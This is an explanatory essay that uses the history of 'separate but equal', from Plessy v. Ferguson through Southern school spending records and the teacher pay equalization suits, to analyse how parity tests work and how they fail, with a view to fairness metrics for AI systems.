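# Separate but equal as a test of equality, and parity metrics for AI systems

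## What the Plessy rule required, and what any parity test requires

From 1896 to 1954, the constitutional doctrine of "separate but equal" let American states segregate people by race so long as the facilities for each race were equal. Its authority came from *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), a U.S. Supreme Court case about railway cars. States relied on it most heavily for public schools, until the Court abandoned it for schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). The doctrine is an example of a parity test, a rule that an institution passes when some chosen quantity is equal, within a stated tolerance, across chosen groups of people. Developers and auditors now run parity tests on AI systems, such as comparing how often a lending model approves applicants of different races. American courts spent decades working out what such a rule requires and who must prove a violation.

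### The clause, the railway act and the arrest

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids any state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws." The National Park Service's *The Road to Separate but Equal* explains the clause as a duty to treat people the same way as others in the same or a similar situation. That leaves open whose situations are similar and what counts as the same treatment.

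In 1890 Louisiana passed an act requiring every railway in the state to provide "equal but separate accommodations for the white, and colored races". A company could run two or more coaches per train or partition a single coach. The conductor assigned each passenger to a coach or compartment. A passenger who insisted on using the wrong one, or a railway officer who insisted on putting a passenger there, faced a fine of $25 or up to twenty days in the parish prison. The act exempted street railways and nurses attending children of the other race. The sections that the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted do not define either race or set a standard for deciding whether two coaches are equal.

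A committee of New Orleans residents led by Louis Martinet, a Black lawyer and doctor, set out to challenge the act in court. Margo (1990), in *The Impact of Separate-but-Equal*, recounts two attempts. In February 1892 Daniel Desdunes took a seat in a white car bound for Mobile, Alabama. The committee chose an out-of-state destination because it expected to win by arguing that the federal government controlled interstate commerce. In May Louisiana's highest court held, in an unrelated case, that the act did not cover interstate passengers, so that argument was no longer available. On June 7 Homer Plessy boarded a train from New Orleans to Covington, a route entirely within Louisiana. According to the court papers, Plessy was seven-eighths Caucasian and one-eighth African, and the African ancestry was not visible. The railway cooperated because it objected to the cost of extra cars, according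 to CUNY's *Focal Case Summary Plessy v. Ferguson*. Plessy held a first-class ticket, refused to move, and went to jail. Judge John Ferguson rejected the constitutional objection, the state's highest court upheld that ruling, and Plessy's lawyers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

### Whether the cars were equal

Nobody in the case disputed that the cars were equal. Plessy's lawyers, Tourgée and Walker, complained in their *Brief for Plaintiff in Error* that the act failed to enforce "substantial equality", since a conductor could assign passengers without regard to it. But they were objecting to how the statute was drafted, and did not claim that the coach Plessy refused was dirtier, older or more crowded than the one he chose. Opposing counsel, Morse (October Term 1895), relied on this omission in *Brief on Behalf of Defendant in Error*. Morse argued that because the act required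 equal accommodations, the Court had to assume "in the absence of proof to the contrary" that they were equal in every respect, and added that equal did not mean identical.

The justices took the case on those terms and considered only whether the state could require separate coaches and have conductors sort people into them. The "separate but equal" decision therefore contains no finding that anything was equal. It does contain, in Morse's two remarks, two principles used in the later school cases, that whoever alleges inequality must prove it and that some unstated amount of difference is tolerable.

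Tourgée and Walker objected to the sorting itself. A busy conductor, they wrote, could not settle a question of ancestry that might defeat a careful tribunal. They argued that the reputation of being white was a kind of property, which a conductor could destroy by sending a passenger to the car for Black people. To show its worth, they asked what a young lawyer would give to pass for white in a country where white people owned nineteen-twentieths of the property and controlled ninety-nine hundredths of the business opportunities. They also thought the exemption for nurses showed that white passengers could bear a Black person's presence as long as that person was a servant. Finally, they denied that equal protection was only "comparative", a matter of one race getting as much as another. They argued that it guaranteed everyone the rights of a citizen in a free country, so a state could violate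 it while treating both races alike.

### The majority and Harlan

Justice Henry Billings Brown, writing for seven justices against one, began by reading the clause narrowly. He held that it secured equality before the law, and that its framers could not have meant it to enforce "social, as distinguished from political equality". Jury service counted as political, and the Court had already stopped states from excluding Black men from juries. In settings Brown considered social, such as schools, theatres and railway carriages, a state could use its police power, the general authority to regulate for public order and welfare, as long as the regulation was reasonable. A legislature could judge reasonableness by "the established usages, customs and traditions of the people", so an existing custom would seldom count as unreasonable. Brown's main evidence that separation was reasonable was that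 Congress required separate schools in the District of Columbia and nobody seemed to have questioned them.

Plessy's lawyers had asked what would then stop a state from assigning railway cars by hair color, or making Black and white people walk on opposite sides of the street, on the theory that one side is as good as the other. Brown replied that a law must aim in good faith at the public good and must not serve "for the annoyance or oppression of a particular class". He cited the Court's decision against San Francisco, whose officials had used a laundry ordinance to shut out Chinese owners. Purpose therefore counted in principle, but Brown did not examine the purpose of Louisiana's act.

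Brown wrote that if the act seemed to mark Black people as inferior, that was "solely because the colored race chooses to put that construction upon it." He argued that if a Black majority in some legislature passed the same law, white people would surely not conclude that they were inferior. This thought experiment swaps the races but leaves out the rest of the history. It works only if both races start from the same position, which Tourgée and Walker denied in their brief, using the property figures.

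Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that everyone knew the act existed to keep Black people out of white coaches, and that saying it bound both races alike did "not meet the difficulty". He thought courts had no business judging whether the law was reasonable, only whether the state had the power to pass it. In his view it did not, because "Our Constitution is color-blind". He added that the Court's reasoning would also allow a state to separate Black and white jurors with a partition, both in the jury box and in the room where they deliberated.

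These opinions draw on two ideas of equality, and later cases repeatedly return to both. Formal equality means treating people alike if they are alike in the respect the rule names, whatever their starting positions. Justice Brown's opinion applies only this idea, since each race has a coach and is barred from the other's. Substantive equality considers people's actual position and opportunities, and may require different treatment to even them out. Tourgée and Walker's point about property relies on this second idea. Harlan is harder to classify. His evidence concerned the act's actual effects on people, but a color-blind rule is formal. In the same passage, he expected white Americans to stay dominant in wealth, education and power "for all time" if they held to the principles of constitutional liberty, and nothing in his dissent would have required Louisiana to change that dominance.

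### How later cases filled in "equal"

Dickinson College's *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education (1899)* reports, citing the historian Michael Klarman, that the Court of that era heard only one case on racial inequality in education. The case came from Augusta, Georgia, where the county school board had run the Ware High School for Black pupils since 1880, charging ten dollars a year. In 1897 the board closed the school, used the building for primary classes, and kept spending tax money on high schools for white pupils. Black parents who paid the same tax sued.

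In the U.S. Supreme Court's account of the facts in *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education* (1899), the school board and the Black parents compared different groups of children. The board compared Black high school students with younger Black children. The high school served about sixty, while some three hundred younger children had no school place, and the same building and money would teach many more of them to read. The parents, comparing Black children with white ones, replied that if there was too little money for Black primary schools, it was because the board had given white schools more than their share. Their lawyer, George Edmunds, noted that nobody had suggested that any white child lacked a seat in the primary grades or the high school.

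Harlan, writing for the Court, accepted the board's comparison. The parents had asked for an order stopping public money for the white high school. Harlan reasoned that such an order would take something from white children and give nothing to Black ones. Reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is now known as levelling down. Harlan's objection to it has force, but less than he gave it, because the trial judge had barred spending on the white high school only *until* the board offered Black pupils equal facilities. The board could have complied by reopening the Black high school it had just shut. Harlan suggested that a suit to compel a Black high school might have raised "different questions" if the plaintiffs could show that the board had abused its discretion and acted out of racial hostility to Black people. Short of a "clear and unmistakable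 disregard of rights", federal courts would leave school management to the states.

Margo, borrowing a term from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, calls the board's argument the defense of compensating inequalities. A board using this defense admits that Black pupils have less of one thing and points to something else it has given them. Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McCabe v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway Company* (1914) seemed to close off that defense. Oklahoma's separate coach law let railways run sleeping, dining and chair cars for white passengers only. As the Court described it, the state reasoned that too few Black travellers might want such cars to justify the outlay. The Court rejected this reasoning because the right to equal protection is personal and does not depend on how many people share the complaint. If a railway acting under state authority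 gives one passenger a convenience and denies it to another "under substantially the same circumstances", the second passenger has a constitutional grievance. A railway could still consider cost when deciding whether to offer a service at all. Under this principle, one Black pupil in Augusta who wanted a high school education would have had as good a claim as sixty.

The Black plaintiffs in McCabe still lost. Because the right was personal, each plaintiff had to prove their own injury, but they had sued before the law took effect, and none of them had asked for a berth and been refused.

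In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who belongs to which group. Martha Lum, an American citizen of Chinese descent, went to the opening day of the Rosedale Consolidated High School in Mississippi. At the noon recess the superintendent told her not to come back. Mississippi's constitution required separate schools for "the white and colored races", and the state's highest court read "colored" to include everyone who was not white. Her lawyers argued that "colored" described only one race, and that if white children needed protection from mixing, a Chinese child deserved the same protection. They did not ask for an end to separate schools. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that the state could define the groups as it had. States could evidently define them differently, since Harlan had complained in 1896 that a Chinese passenger could ride in Louisiana's white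 coaches while a Black citizen could not.

Neither Taft's opinion nor the passages he quoted from the state court compared two actual schools. Mississippi drew one map of school districts for white children and another for "colored" children, and the Rosedale district had no colored school. Taft assumed that there was one elsewhere within convenient reach, and wrote that the petition should have said so if there was not. He framed the question as whether a state denies equal protection to a Chinese citizen whom it gives facilities "equal to that offered to all", so he assumed the schools were equal in posing the question.

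State laws provided further ways to avoid the requirement, several of which Margo collects. Mississippi's school code of 1930 allowed officials to discontinue a separate school when average monthly attendance fell below five pupils. West Virginia set the minimum at ten, with an exception where a smaller school was practicable. These rules in effect restored low demand as an excuse, sixteen years after McCabe had ruled it out for railways. Attendance also depends on the school itself. If the building is bad enough or far enough away, fewer than five children will come, so neglecting a school could create the grounds for closing it. Distance alone seldom helped a plaintiff. As lawyers commonly understood the doctrine, a Black child who walked much farther than a white child, with no school bus, had no claim unless the distance was "unreasonable" or the journey physically dangerous.

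### The general form

A parity test has two groups, A and B; a quantity m that someone measures for each; a tolerance e; and the requirement

|m(A) − m(B)| ≤ e.

The gap between the two groups on the chosen measure must be no larger than the tolerance, e. Somebody has to choose the groups, the measure, the tolerance and where the test applies. Mississippi's judges chose the groups when they ruled that Martha Lum was not white. Georgia's high court compared a different pair in Cumming. It said the board had discriminated by sex more than by race, because the tax supported a high school for white girls and none for white boys. Georgia's legislature had chosen what to measure in Augusta's local schools in an 1872 act, which required trustees to provide the same facilities to each race in schoolhouses and fixtures, teachers' attainments and abilities, and length of term. The board argued that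 this list did not apply to high schools at all, which is a choice about where the test applies. No court put a number on the tolerance. "Substantial" equality left e to whichever judge heard the case, and Tushnet expected courts to go on accepting some inequalities as reasonable, since no two facilities are ever exactly the same.

An invented county shows how the result depends on these choices. It has a white school with 200 pupils and a Black school with 400. Each has five teachers, pays each teacher $50 a month, and opens for eight months a year. If m is monthly pay or length of term, the gap is zero and the county passes. If m is pupils per teacher, the white school has 40 and the Black school has 80. If m is spending on teachers per pupil, each school spends $2,000 a year, or $10 per white child and $5 per Black child. The county passes on that measure if the tolerance is $5 but fails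 if it is $4.

Now suppose the Black school is so far from most farms that half its pupils stop attending. Enrolment drops to 200. Both schools now have classes of 40 and spend $10 per pupil, so the county passes on every measure, even with a tolerance of zero. The 200 children at home are no longer counted in the denominator. An official who counted all children of school age would still find spending of $10 per white child and $5 per Black child.

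### Four ways the rule can fail

A parity rule fails most plainly when the measured quantity is unequal and nobody enforces the rule. This was true of segregated schools for most of the period, when spending gaps far exceeded any tolerance a court could have had in mind. Black newspapers reported the gaps and published statistics recorded them, so ignorance does not explain the lack of enforcement. Margo attributes the delay to hostile courts, the work each suit involved, and a shortage of money and staff at the NAACP, the civil rights organization that brought most of the later cases. In many states the remedy was a writ of mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a legal duty, and a plaintiff might have to win a new one every year. Even where the inequality was obvious, collecting the evidence to prove it was very expensive. Plaintiffs also lost their jobs or risked violence.

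A county can also equalize the wrong quantity. In the invented example, salaries and school terms are equal, but one group's classes are twice the size of the other's. Georgia's statutory list has the same gap. It covers buildings, teachers and the calendar, but omits the number of children per teacher. Lawyers of the period worked mostly with tangible factors, the features of a school that anyone can count, and a board that knows which of these a court will count can spend its money on them.

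Even if provision is equal on a good measure, the children may start from different places. A child whose parents cannot read gets less help at home than a child whose parents can, and in the South of 1900 that difference followed race closely, because slaveholders had kept literacy from the people they enslaved. Identical schools would have preserved much of this gap. Margo argues that closing it would have taken a different doctrine, "separate-plus-redistribution", under which Black schools received more than white ones, and adds that this was politically impossible. A parity test on school inputs can confirm formal equality, but it does not show whether the children end up with equal chances, which is a matter of substantive equality.

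The remaining failure is the one Harlan and Plessy's lawyers alleged, that the separation itself does the harm. No choice of m or e repairs this, because anyone who computes m(A) and m(B) for separate coaches has already accepted the sorting into A and B. The jury box with a partition could have identical chairs on either side. A legislature could write a rule that counted separation as a breach, and at least one had. Brown's opinion in *Plessy* mentions an earlier case, Railroad Company v. Brown, about a railway whose charter said that no person should be excluded from the cars on account of color. The company offered Black passengers separate cars as good as the white ones, but the Court held that the charter entitled them to ride in the same cars. Morse answered that a company must keep the terms of its own charter, and that Louisiana had imposed no such term.

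These failures call for different evidence, and the most common kind proves the least about the doctrine. A plaintiff who shows that m is unequal defeats one school board's defense. The board can then raise the Black school's figure, or lower the white school's, and continue segregating. Parents in the next county need their own figures and their own suit. The trial judge's order in Augusta would have lapsed once a Black high school of equal standard opened. Proof that a board has broken the rule gives a court no reason to think the rule is wrong. To attack the rule itself, a litigant has to grant that the facilities are equal and show that an injury remains. Tourgée and Walker came close to that in 1896 by leaving the quality of the coach out of their case, but the Court treated their silence as grounds to assume equality and inquired no further.

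## What the school records showed, 1890 to 1950

Southern states that ran separate schools kept separate accounts for them, and their education departments published many of the figures in regular reports. States without legal segregation seldom divided their figures by race (Collins and Margo, 2003, *Historical Perspectives on Racial Differences in Schooling in the United States*). Most of the evidence on whether the schools were equal therefore comes from the officials who ran them.

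Spending on teachers' salaries has the longest usable record. *Race and Schooling in the South* (Margo, 1990) divides each state's salary spending for each race by the number of pupils of that race in class on an average day. The table gives the Black figure as a share of the white one, so 1.00 means parity.

| State | c. 1890 | c. 1910 | c. 1935 | c. 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
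| North Carolina | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Louisiana | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Mississippi | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Delaware | no figure | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The ratio of spending per Black pupil to spending per white pupil fell between 1890 and 1910 in every state with figures for both dates. In 1910 Louisiana spent $9.03 per Black pupil and $53.76 per white pupil, in 1950 dollars. Spending per Black pupil could rise even as the ratio fell. Alabama doubled its spending per Black pupil between 1890 and 1935 but multiplied its spending per white pupil by six. Delaware spent almost exactly $129.50 on each Black pupil and each white pupil in 1935, so a state could fund two separate systems equally, at least on this measure.

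Thomas Jesse Jones, a specialist at the federal Bureau of Education, directed the period's most comprehensive survey of segregated schools, *Negro education* (1917), in cooperation with the Phelps-Stokes Fund. Jones found that for every dollar Southern schools spent on teachers' salaries per white child aged 6 to 14, they spent 29 cents per Black child. The figure was 58 cents in counties where Black people made up 10 to 25 percent of the population and 14 cents where they made up 50 to 75 percent. The whole South had 64 public high schools for Black children.

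Two decades later the gap was still wide. *An American Dilemma* (1944), by the economist Gunnar Myrdal, reports that ten Southern states spent $17.04 in running costs for each Black pupil in attendance in 1935–36, and $49.30 for each white pupil. Black children were 28 percent of the enrolment in these states and got 3 percent of the money for school transport.

### Why some states were near parity in 1890

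In 1890, Alabama, Kentucky and North Carolina spent about the same per pupil on Black and white pupils, but Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi already spent only about half as much per Black pupil as per white pupil.

The Bureau of Education reprinted state superintendents' comments on how they divided school money. Alabama distributed its school fund to townships by the number of school-age children and kept each race's share separate. In Arkansas, which is missing from the 1890 series, Superintendent Josiah Shinn wrote that most local directors kept the two races' schools open for the same length of time. He added that Black men could serve as directors, and were the directors in a large majority of districts in eastern Arkansas. Shinn was defending his state's record, but his account fits a period when some Black men still voted and held local office.

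This was parity at a very low level. Southern public schools spent 43 percent as much per pupil as schools elsewhere in the country, and opened for an average of 92 days a year. Spending per pupil present also overstates how equally Alabama funded its schools. About 30 percent of Southern Black children aged 5 to 20 attended school in 1890, compared with 48 percent of white children. If a state splits its money equally among all children of school age, and a smaller share of Black children attend, Black schools will have more money per pupil present. Alabama's Black schools had slightly less, so the state was probably spending well under an equal amount per Black child of school age.

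### How local boards diverted the money

In *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools*, Margo (1990) attributes the fall after 1890 to the loss of the Black vote and a growing demand for better white schools. Once Black parents lost the vote, school boards no longer had to answer to them. Southern legislatures made voting conditional on literacy, property, long residence or payment of a poll tax, and exempted many white men through "grandfather" clauses. The historian Morgan Kousser compared elections before and after these changes and found that Black turnout fell by 62 percent and white turnout by 26 percent.

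Baker (2016) explains in *Finding the Fat* that Georgia still gave each county a share of the state school fund equal to its share of the state's school-age children, Black and white. Most American states used a similar rule. The county board could then divide the money more or less as it liked. Georgia law required boards to provide both races with equally able teachers and equal terms only "as far as practicable", and the state's attorney general thought the legislature had given them "almost supreme power" over the fund. Grand juries chose the board members. Baker matched 534 of the 946 members serving in 1914 to census records and found four who were not white.

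The incentive to divert money depended on how many Black children a county had. Let w be the white share of pupils, z the budget per pupil, and e_w and e_b the spending per white and per Black pupil. Then

w·e_w + (1 − w)·e_b = z.

If z is fixed, cutting e_b by one dollar raises e_w by (1 − w)/w dollars. The white schools gain 11 cents per pupil in a county where a tenth of the pupils are Black, $3 where three-quarters are Black, and $9 where nine-tenths are Black. White families in heavily Black counties could therefore have good schools without taxing themselves, and Jones found the widest gaps in those counties. Officials understood this, and one superintendent explained, "Colored children are mighty profitable to us." Another, in Caldwell Parish, Louisiana, reported in 1907 that seven of the parish's ten wards had a local school tax. The other three were mostly Black, and the white people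 there already had all the money they wanted for their schools.

Diversion of money from Black schools accounts for only part of the gap. Mississippi's spending per Black pupil fell by $1.60 between 1890 and 1910. Black children were 55 percent of those attending, so shifting that money to white schools would have added $1.96 per white pupil, but the actual increase was $9.26. Most of the widening came from new money that boards spent on white schools, much of it from local taxes. White taxpayers had resisted such taxes while Black schools received an equal share. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 restricted the vote and, for the first time, let the remaining voters in a school district tax property for schools. The number of districts that had done so rose from 114 in 1904 to 1,200 in 1910.

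It is harder to establish how much of this was due to disenfranchisement itself. Margo uses differences among Louisiana's parishes in 1896 to estimate that the loss of Black voters explains 23 percent of the later fall in the spending ratio. The key coefficient is imprecise, and the estimate is probably too low because fraud had corrupted the registration figures. Baker argues that lower spending per Black pupil in heavily Black counties need not prove bias, because a few scattered Black families need many tiny schools, and those buildings can take more pupils at little extra cost. Scale could explain some of the pattern, but not why superintendents boasted about the transfer.

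*Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* makes a better comparison by pairing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which are likely to resemble each other apart from their voting laws. Disenfranchisement cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent and had no significant effect in white schools. White pupils could still have gained through better-paid teachers, longer terms or new buildings.

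### Why boards spent anything on Black schools

Myrdal thought a lingering belief in equal opportunity kept Southern whites from ending public schooling for Black children altogether. Margo thinks the threat of a lawsuit mattered too, because even a Southern state court would have struggled to excuse a county with no Black elementary schools. Employers also had a reason to support Black schools, because they needed workers. When the board in Wilson County, North Carolina, failed to find a site for a Black school in one district, at least a third of the best Black tenants and laborers moved to districts that had one. Several farmers then offered land for free.

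Baker used Georgia's accounting rules to test these explanations. The state counted school-age children only once every five years, so a county's allotment could jump or drop when a new count took effect, even if little had changed in the county that year. Baker compared spending before and after the 1913 count. For each dollar per pupil that a county lost, it cut teaching expenditure by $1.43 per white pupil and left expenditure per Black pupil almost unchanged. The white figure can exceed a dollar because the loss is averaged over all pupils, while nearly all of the cuts fell on white schools.

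Boards that cared about Black pupils, or expected to profit from educating them better, would be expected to spend more on them when money was plentiful and less when it was short. Baker concludes that boards instead spent only the minimum needed to claim compliance with "separate but equal" or to keep workers from leaving. The test cannot distinguish between these two motives. The estimate covers counties that gained money as well as counties that lost it, so it also implies that Black pupils saw little of any increase.

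### How the choice of measure changed the gap

In Alabama in the mid-1930s, how equal Black and white schools appeared depended on the measure. Black schools opened for 127 days a year and white schools for 144, a ratio of 0.88. Black classes averaged 36.7 pupils and white classes 26.1. The ratio of salaries per pupil was 0.33. *Special Problems of Negro Education* (Wilkerson 1939), a study for a presidential advisory committee, puts school property at $20 per Black pupil and $111 per white pupil, a ratio of about 0.19. Under a standard that tolerated a 15 percent gap, the state would have passed on the length of the school year but failed on the other three measures.

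The length of Alabama's school terms also changed much faster than the state's other measures. Around 1890 the Black term was 75 days and the white term 70. By 1910 the white term was longer, at 131 days to 97. The gap then closed, and Collins and Margo report that by 1940 the two terms were similar on average and varied much less from county to county. An official who compared only term lengths in 1940 would have seen little inequality, but a few years earlier Wilkerson had found a fivefold gap in buildings and equipment.

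Salary spending is also an imperfect measure, since boards paid Black teachers less partly because they were Black, and that part of the gap does not reflect how well they taught. Alabama's figures for 1935 allow a rough correction. Spending per pupil is roughly a teacher's monthly pay, times the months of school, times the number of teachers per pupil. With equal pay, the Black-to-white spending ratio would have been about 0.63, because the difference in terms multiplies it by 0.88 and the difference in class size by 0.71. The actual ratio was 0.33, which implies that Black teachers earned a little over half of white teachers' monthly pay.

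That correction probably goes too far, because part of the pay gap reflected differences in training. Black teachers had somewhat less formal education, and Wilkerson argues that low pay was one cause. Their salaries in 1935–36 came to $42.50 a month over the full year, which left little for further study. The ratio for teaching quality, if anyone could measure it, would probably lie between the two figures.

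Spending per child also depends on which children are counted. For 1935–36, Wilkerson divided running costs by enrolled pupils and got $13.09 for Black children and $37.87 for white children in ten states. Myrdal's figures, which use pupils in attendance, are about 30 percent higher for both races, so the ratio is 0.35 either way. Counting every school-age child does change the ratio, as it did in the invented county. Jones, who counted this way, put Alabama's ratio at 0.19. Margo used the same survey but divided by average attendance, and got 0.31. The two figures would be consistent if a Black child was about six-tenths as likely as a white child to be in class on a given day.

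State averages hide the worst cases. According to Jones's survey, 37 percent of Black children lived in the counties where boards spent 14 cents on them for every dollar spent on white children, compared with 10 percent of white children. School terms also varied by place. The average term for 18 states in 1935–36 was 167 days for white pupils and 146 for Black pupils, but *An American Dilemma* adds that Southern cities usually gave both races the same term, while terms of three or four months persisted in the rural Deep South.

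Averages can mislead in the other direction too. In Wilkerson's figures, Missouri and Oklahoma spent 14 and 13 percent more per Black pupil than per white pupil. That may reflect where people lived more than any generosity. Myrdal notes that Black families in the North were concentrated in big cities, which had better schools than the white countryside. If the same was true of Missouri, spending on a Black child in St. Louis could have raised the state's Black average even if the child's school was worse than the one for white children across town.

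The recorded value of school property also credited states with buildings that donations had partly paid for. Between 1913 and 1932 the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a Chicago philanthropy, helped build 5,357 Black schools across the South. Taxes covered 64 percent of the cost, the Fund 15 percent, and Black residents 17 percent, mostly in small contributions. In Mississippi, the cost of these buildings equaled nearly nine-tenths of the recorded value of all Black school property. Even with the donations counted, the state had only 7 cents of school property per Black pupil for each dollar per white pupil. Another 1,440 of its 3,753 Black schools met in churches, lodges, old stores, tenant houses and whatever else was available.

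### The rise of the 1940s

Across the South, the spending ratio rose from 0.45 in 1940 to 0.78 in 1954. Margo traces part of the pressure for this increase to the First World War, when large numbers of Black Southerners began moving north. In 1926, the school board of East Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, heard that better schools and longer terms might slow the exodus. It also heard that the parish received $20,000 more from the state each year for Black children than it spent on them, and would lose that money if their families left. Boards lengthened Black school terms and opened some high schools in the 1920s, but the ratio for the whole region hardly changed.

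By the 1940s, Black Southerners and the NAACP had begun to win in court, including suits over teachers' pay. The war also made racial discrimination a national issue. By the end of the decade, Southern officials could see that segregation itself was in danger, and they spent more on Black schools hoping to save it. The effect of this pressure varied by state, with North Carolina reaching 0.93 by 1950 while Mississippi was still at 0.31.

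Most of the early rise in the ratio came from teachers' pay. Between 1940 and 1950 the ratio rose by 22 percentage points, and Margo calculates that it would have risen by only 7 if Black teachers' relative pay had stayed the same. Classrooms improved too, though less than one might infer from the ratio. In Alabama the average Black class shrank from 36.7 pupils in 1935 to 28.1 in 1950, when the average white class had 24.7.

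### Who published the figures, and who acted on them

Federal officials compiled the states' accounts, first in Jones's survey and then in a series of reports that David Blose and Ambrose Caliver continued into the 1930s. Black scholars, including W. E. B. Du Bois, Horace Mann Bond and Charles Johnson, published their own studies. In *Negro Education*, a review of Jones's survey, Du Bois (1918) credited the survey with full statistics on public spending and noted that it carried the prestige of the United States government. Many states did not publish full accounts by race, and Wilkerson could compare running costs in only ten of the eighteen segregated systems studied, but the pattern was clear without the other eight.

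Myrdal thought ignorance was part of the trouble, and expected ordinary white people to be fairer if they knew the facts. Educated white Southerners often told visitors, apparently in good faith, that the two races had equal schools, and pointed to a nearby Black college as proof. Myrdal may have been right about some white people, but the officials who had produced the facts knew them best, and they seldom seemed embarrassed. The superintendent of Newton County, Georgia, told a grand jury that only three other counties in the state paid Black teachers as little, and that no county had such a record "in favor of her white boys and girls". The grand jury praised the superintendent's efficiency. In 1926 Louisiana's state superintendent printed a table in which the gap between white and Black teachers' annual salaries grew from $99 in 1900 to $600 in 1925, and wrote that the development of Black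 schools had been "in keeping with public sentiment".

Acting on the figures would also have cost money. Wilkerson estimated that raising the running costs of Black schools to the white level in 1935–36 would have taken another $56 million a year, not counting new buildings, adding about 16 percent to what the eighteen systems already spent on both races. These were poor states. Alabama, Mississippi and Arkansas spent less than $30 per pupil overall, against a national average of $74. The voters who would have had to approve the taxes were nearly all white, and their own children benefited from the existing division. Black parents had the strongest reason to act on the published figures, but few could vote, so their remaining options were to move away or go to court.

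## The teacher pay cases and the test that followed them, 1936 to 1960

In 1936 the NAACP began suing school boards in Southern and border states for paying Black teachers less than white ones. In these equalization suits, the plaintiffs accepted segregation for the purpose of the case and demanded equal provision within it. Unequal pay was easier to prove than any other inequality in the schools. A board could dispute whether two buildings were comparable, but it paid all its teachers in dollars, and Southern salary schedules nearly always set different figures for each race. Virginia gave identical certificates to Black and white teachers who met the same requirements, so a plaintiff there could compare two teachers with the same certificate and the same kind of post who differed only in race.

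### Norfolk's schedule and the Alston ruling

In *Alston v. School Board of City of Norfolk* (1940), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reproduced the city's salary schedule for 1939–40.

| Post | Black, starting | White, starting | Black, maximum | White, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, normal certificate | $597.50 | $850 | $960.10 | $1,425 |
| Elementary, degree | $611 | $937 | $960 | $1,425 |
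| High school, women | $699 | $970 | $1,105.20 | $1,900 |
| High school, men | $784.50 | $1,200 | $1,235 | $2,185 |

The maximum salaries applied only to teachers who had joined before the city stopped its regular increases. A Black man teaching high school started at 65 percent of a white man's starting salary, and his maximum was 57 percent of a white man's maximum. That maximum was $35 more than a white man earned in his first year. Norfolk also paid women teaching high school less than men of the same race. The plaintiffs challenged only the differences by race.

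Melvin Alston was in his fifth year at Booker T. Washington High School and held the highest certificate Virginia issued for high school teaching. He earned $921, while white men with the same certificate earned at least $1,200. An earlier plaintiff, Aline Black, had her case become moot when the board fired her. The trial judge dismissed Alston's suit, ruling that he had accepted the salary by signing a contract for the year. The board also argued that only a teacher under contract could sue over pay. Together, these positions would have barred every teacher from suing over pay, because the contract a teacher needed in order to sue would also have waived the claim.

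The appeals court reversed the dismissal in June 1940. It held that a state violates the Fourteenth Amendment if it pays Black teachers less than equally qualified white teachers for the same work, and that a one-year contract could not waive a teacher's rights in later years. The court had to treat the complaint as true at that stage, so it sent the case back for Alston to prove the facts. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the board's appeal. Margo (1990), in *Teacher Salaries in Black and White*, argues that this refusal eased the burden of proof in later suits, because a plaintiff who could produce a racial schedule had little else to prove.

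The ruling protected teachers who were equally qualified "according to standards which the state itself prescribes", but it did not limit which standards a state could choose.

### How much of the gap was discrimination

To measure the gap across the South, Margo used 2,888 teachers from the 1940 census, 567 of them Black. Black teachers typically earned 59 percent of what white teachers earned in a year. Part of the difference came from shorter school terms, and by the week they earned 63 percent. Margo then estimated how pay varied with age, schooling, sex, marital status and location, separately for each race, and split the gap in two:

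ln W_w − ln W_b = β_w(X_w − X_b) + X_b(β_w − β_b).

W is typical pay, X is a group's average characteristics, and β is the pay that each characteristic brought. The subscripts w and b mean white and Black. The term β_w(X_w − X_b) is the part of the gap due to differences in the teachers' characteristics, such as years of college. The rest, X_b(β_w − β_b), is due to employers paying differently for the same characteristics.

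Lower pay for Black teachers than for white teachers with the same characteristics made up 86 percent of the annual gap. On that estimate, a typical Black teacher would have earned about 58 percent more if white. The true figure could be lower, since the census did not record how good a teacher's college was or how long the teacher had taught. But the method also treats differences in schooling as a fair reason for lower pay, even though Southern states had given Black teachers few places to study for higher degrees.

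School boards also argued that Black graduates had few professions open to them, so more of them applied to teach and would accept less. Nashville's board argued in 1941 that it paid Black teachers less only because they were more numerous. The court asked why, in that case, the board had never hired a Black teacher for a white school. An employer trying to save money would have hired the lower-paid teachers for all its schools. The board lost in 1942.

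Plaintiffs won most of the thirty or more salary cases between 1936 and 1950, but each ruling bound only the board in that case. Some boards adopted a single salary schedule for both races and then placed Black teachers in its lower grades. Atlanta used a merit system that relied partly on subjective ratings, and a federal court held in 1948 that this was racial discrimination. A board that used scores from an outside examination was harder to accuse of rigging the results.

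### South Carolina ties pay to an examination

The National Teacher Examination, which the educational researcher Ben Wood announced in 1939, was a standardized test of what teachers knew. In April 1941, ten months after the Alston ruling, Wood wrote a plan for local authorities to use in classifying teachers' certificates and salaries, according to the historian Scott Baker's *Testing Equality* (1995). Baker argues that Southern officials answered the NAACP's lawsuits by creating "new, more legally defensible forms of discrimination".

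South Carolina adopted the examination statewide. In 1941, its legislature appointed a committee to review how the state certified and paid teachers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, in *United States v. State of South Carolina* (1977), the committee recommended exploring the test because teacher-training colleges varied so much. The committee added that scores were objective and that using them "would not be subject to the accusation" of discrimination. The court took this remark as a sign of good faith. The remark also fits Baker's view that officials wanted a system that would survive a lawsuit, and both readings could be true.

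Under the new system, the top 25 percent of candidates in the state received A certificates, the next 50 percent B, the next 15 percent C and the bottom 10 percent D. The grade affected teachers' pay but not their right to teach. In November 1944, before the system took effect, the state tested about half its teachers. Based on the results, 32 percent of white teachers and 2 percent of Black teachers would get an A, while 1 percent of white teachers and 37 percent of Black teachers would get a D. The state board kept the system, and in 1945 the legislature tied state salary aid to it.

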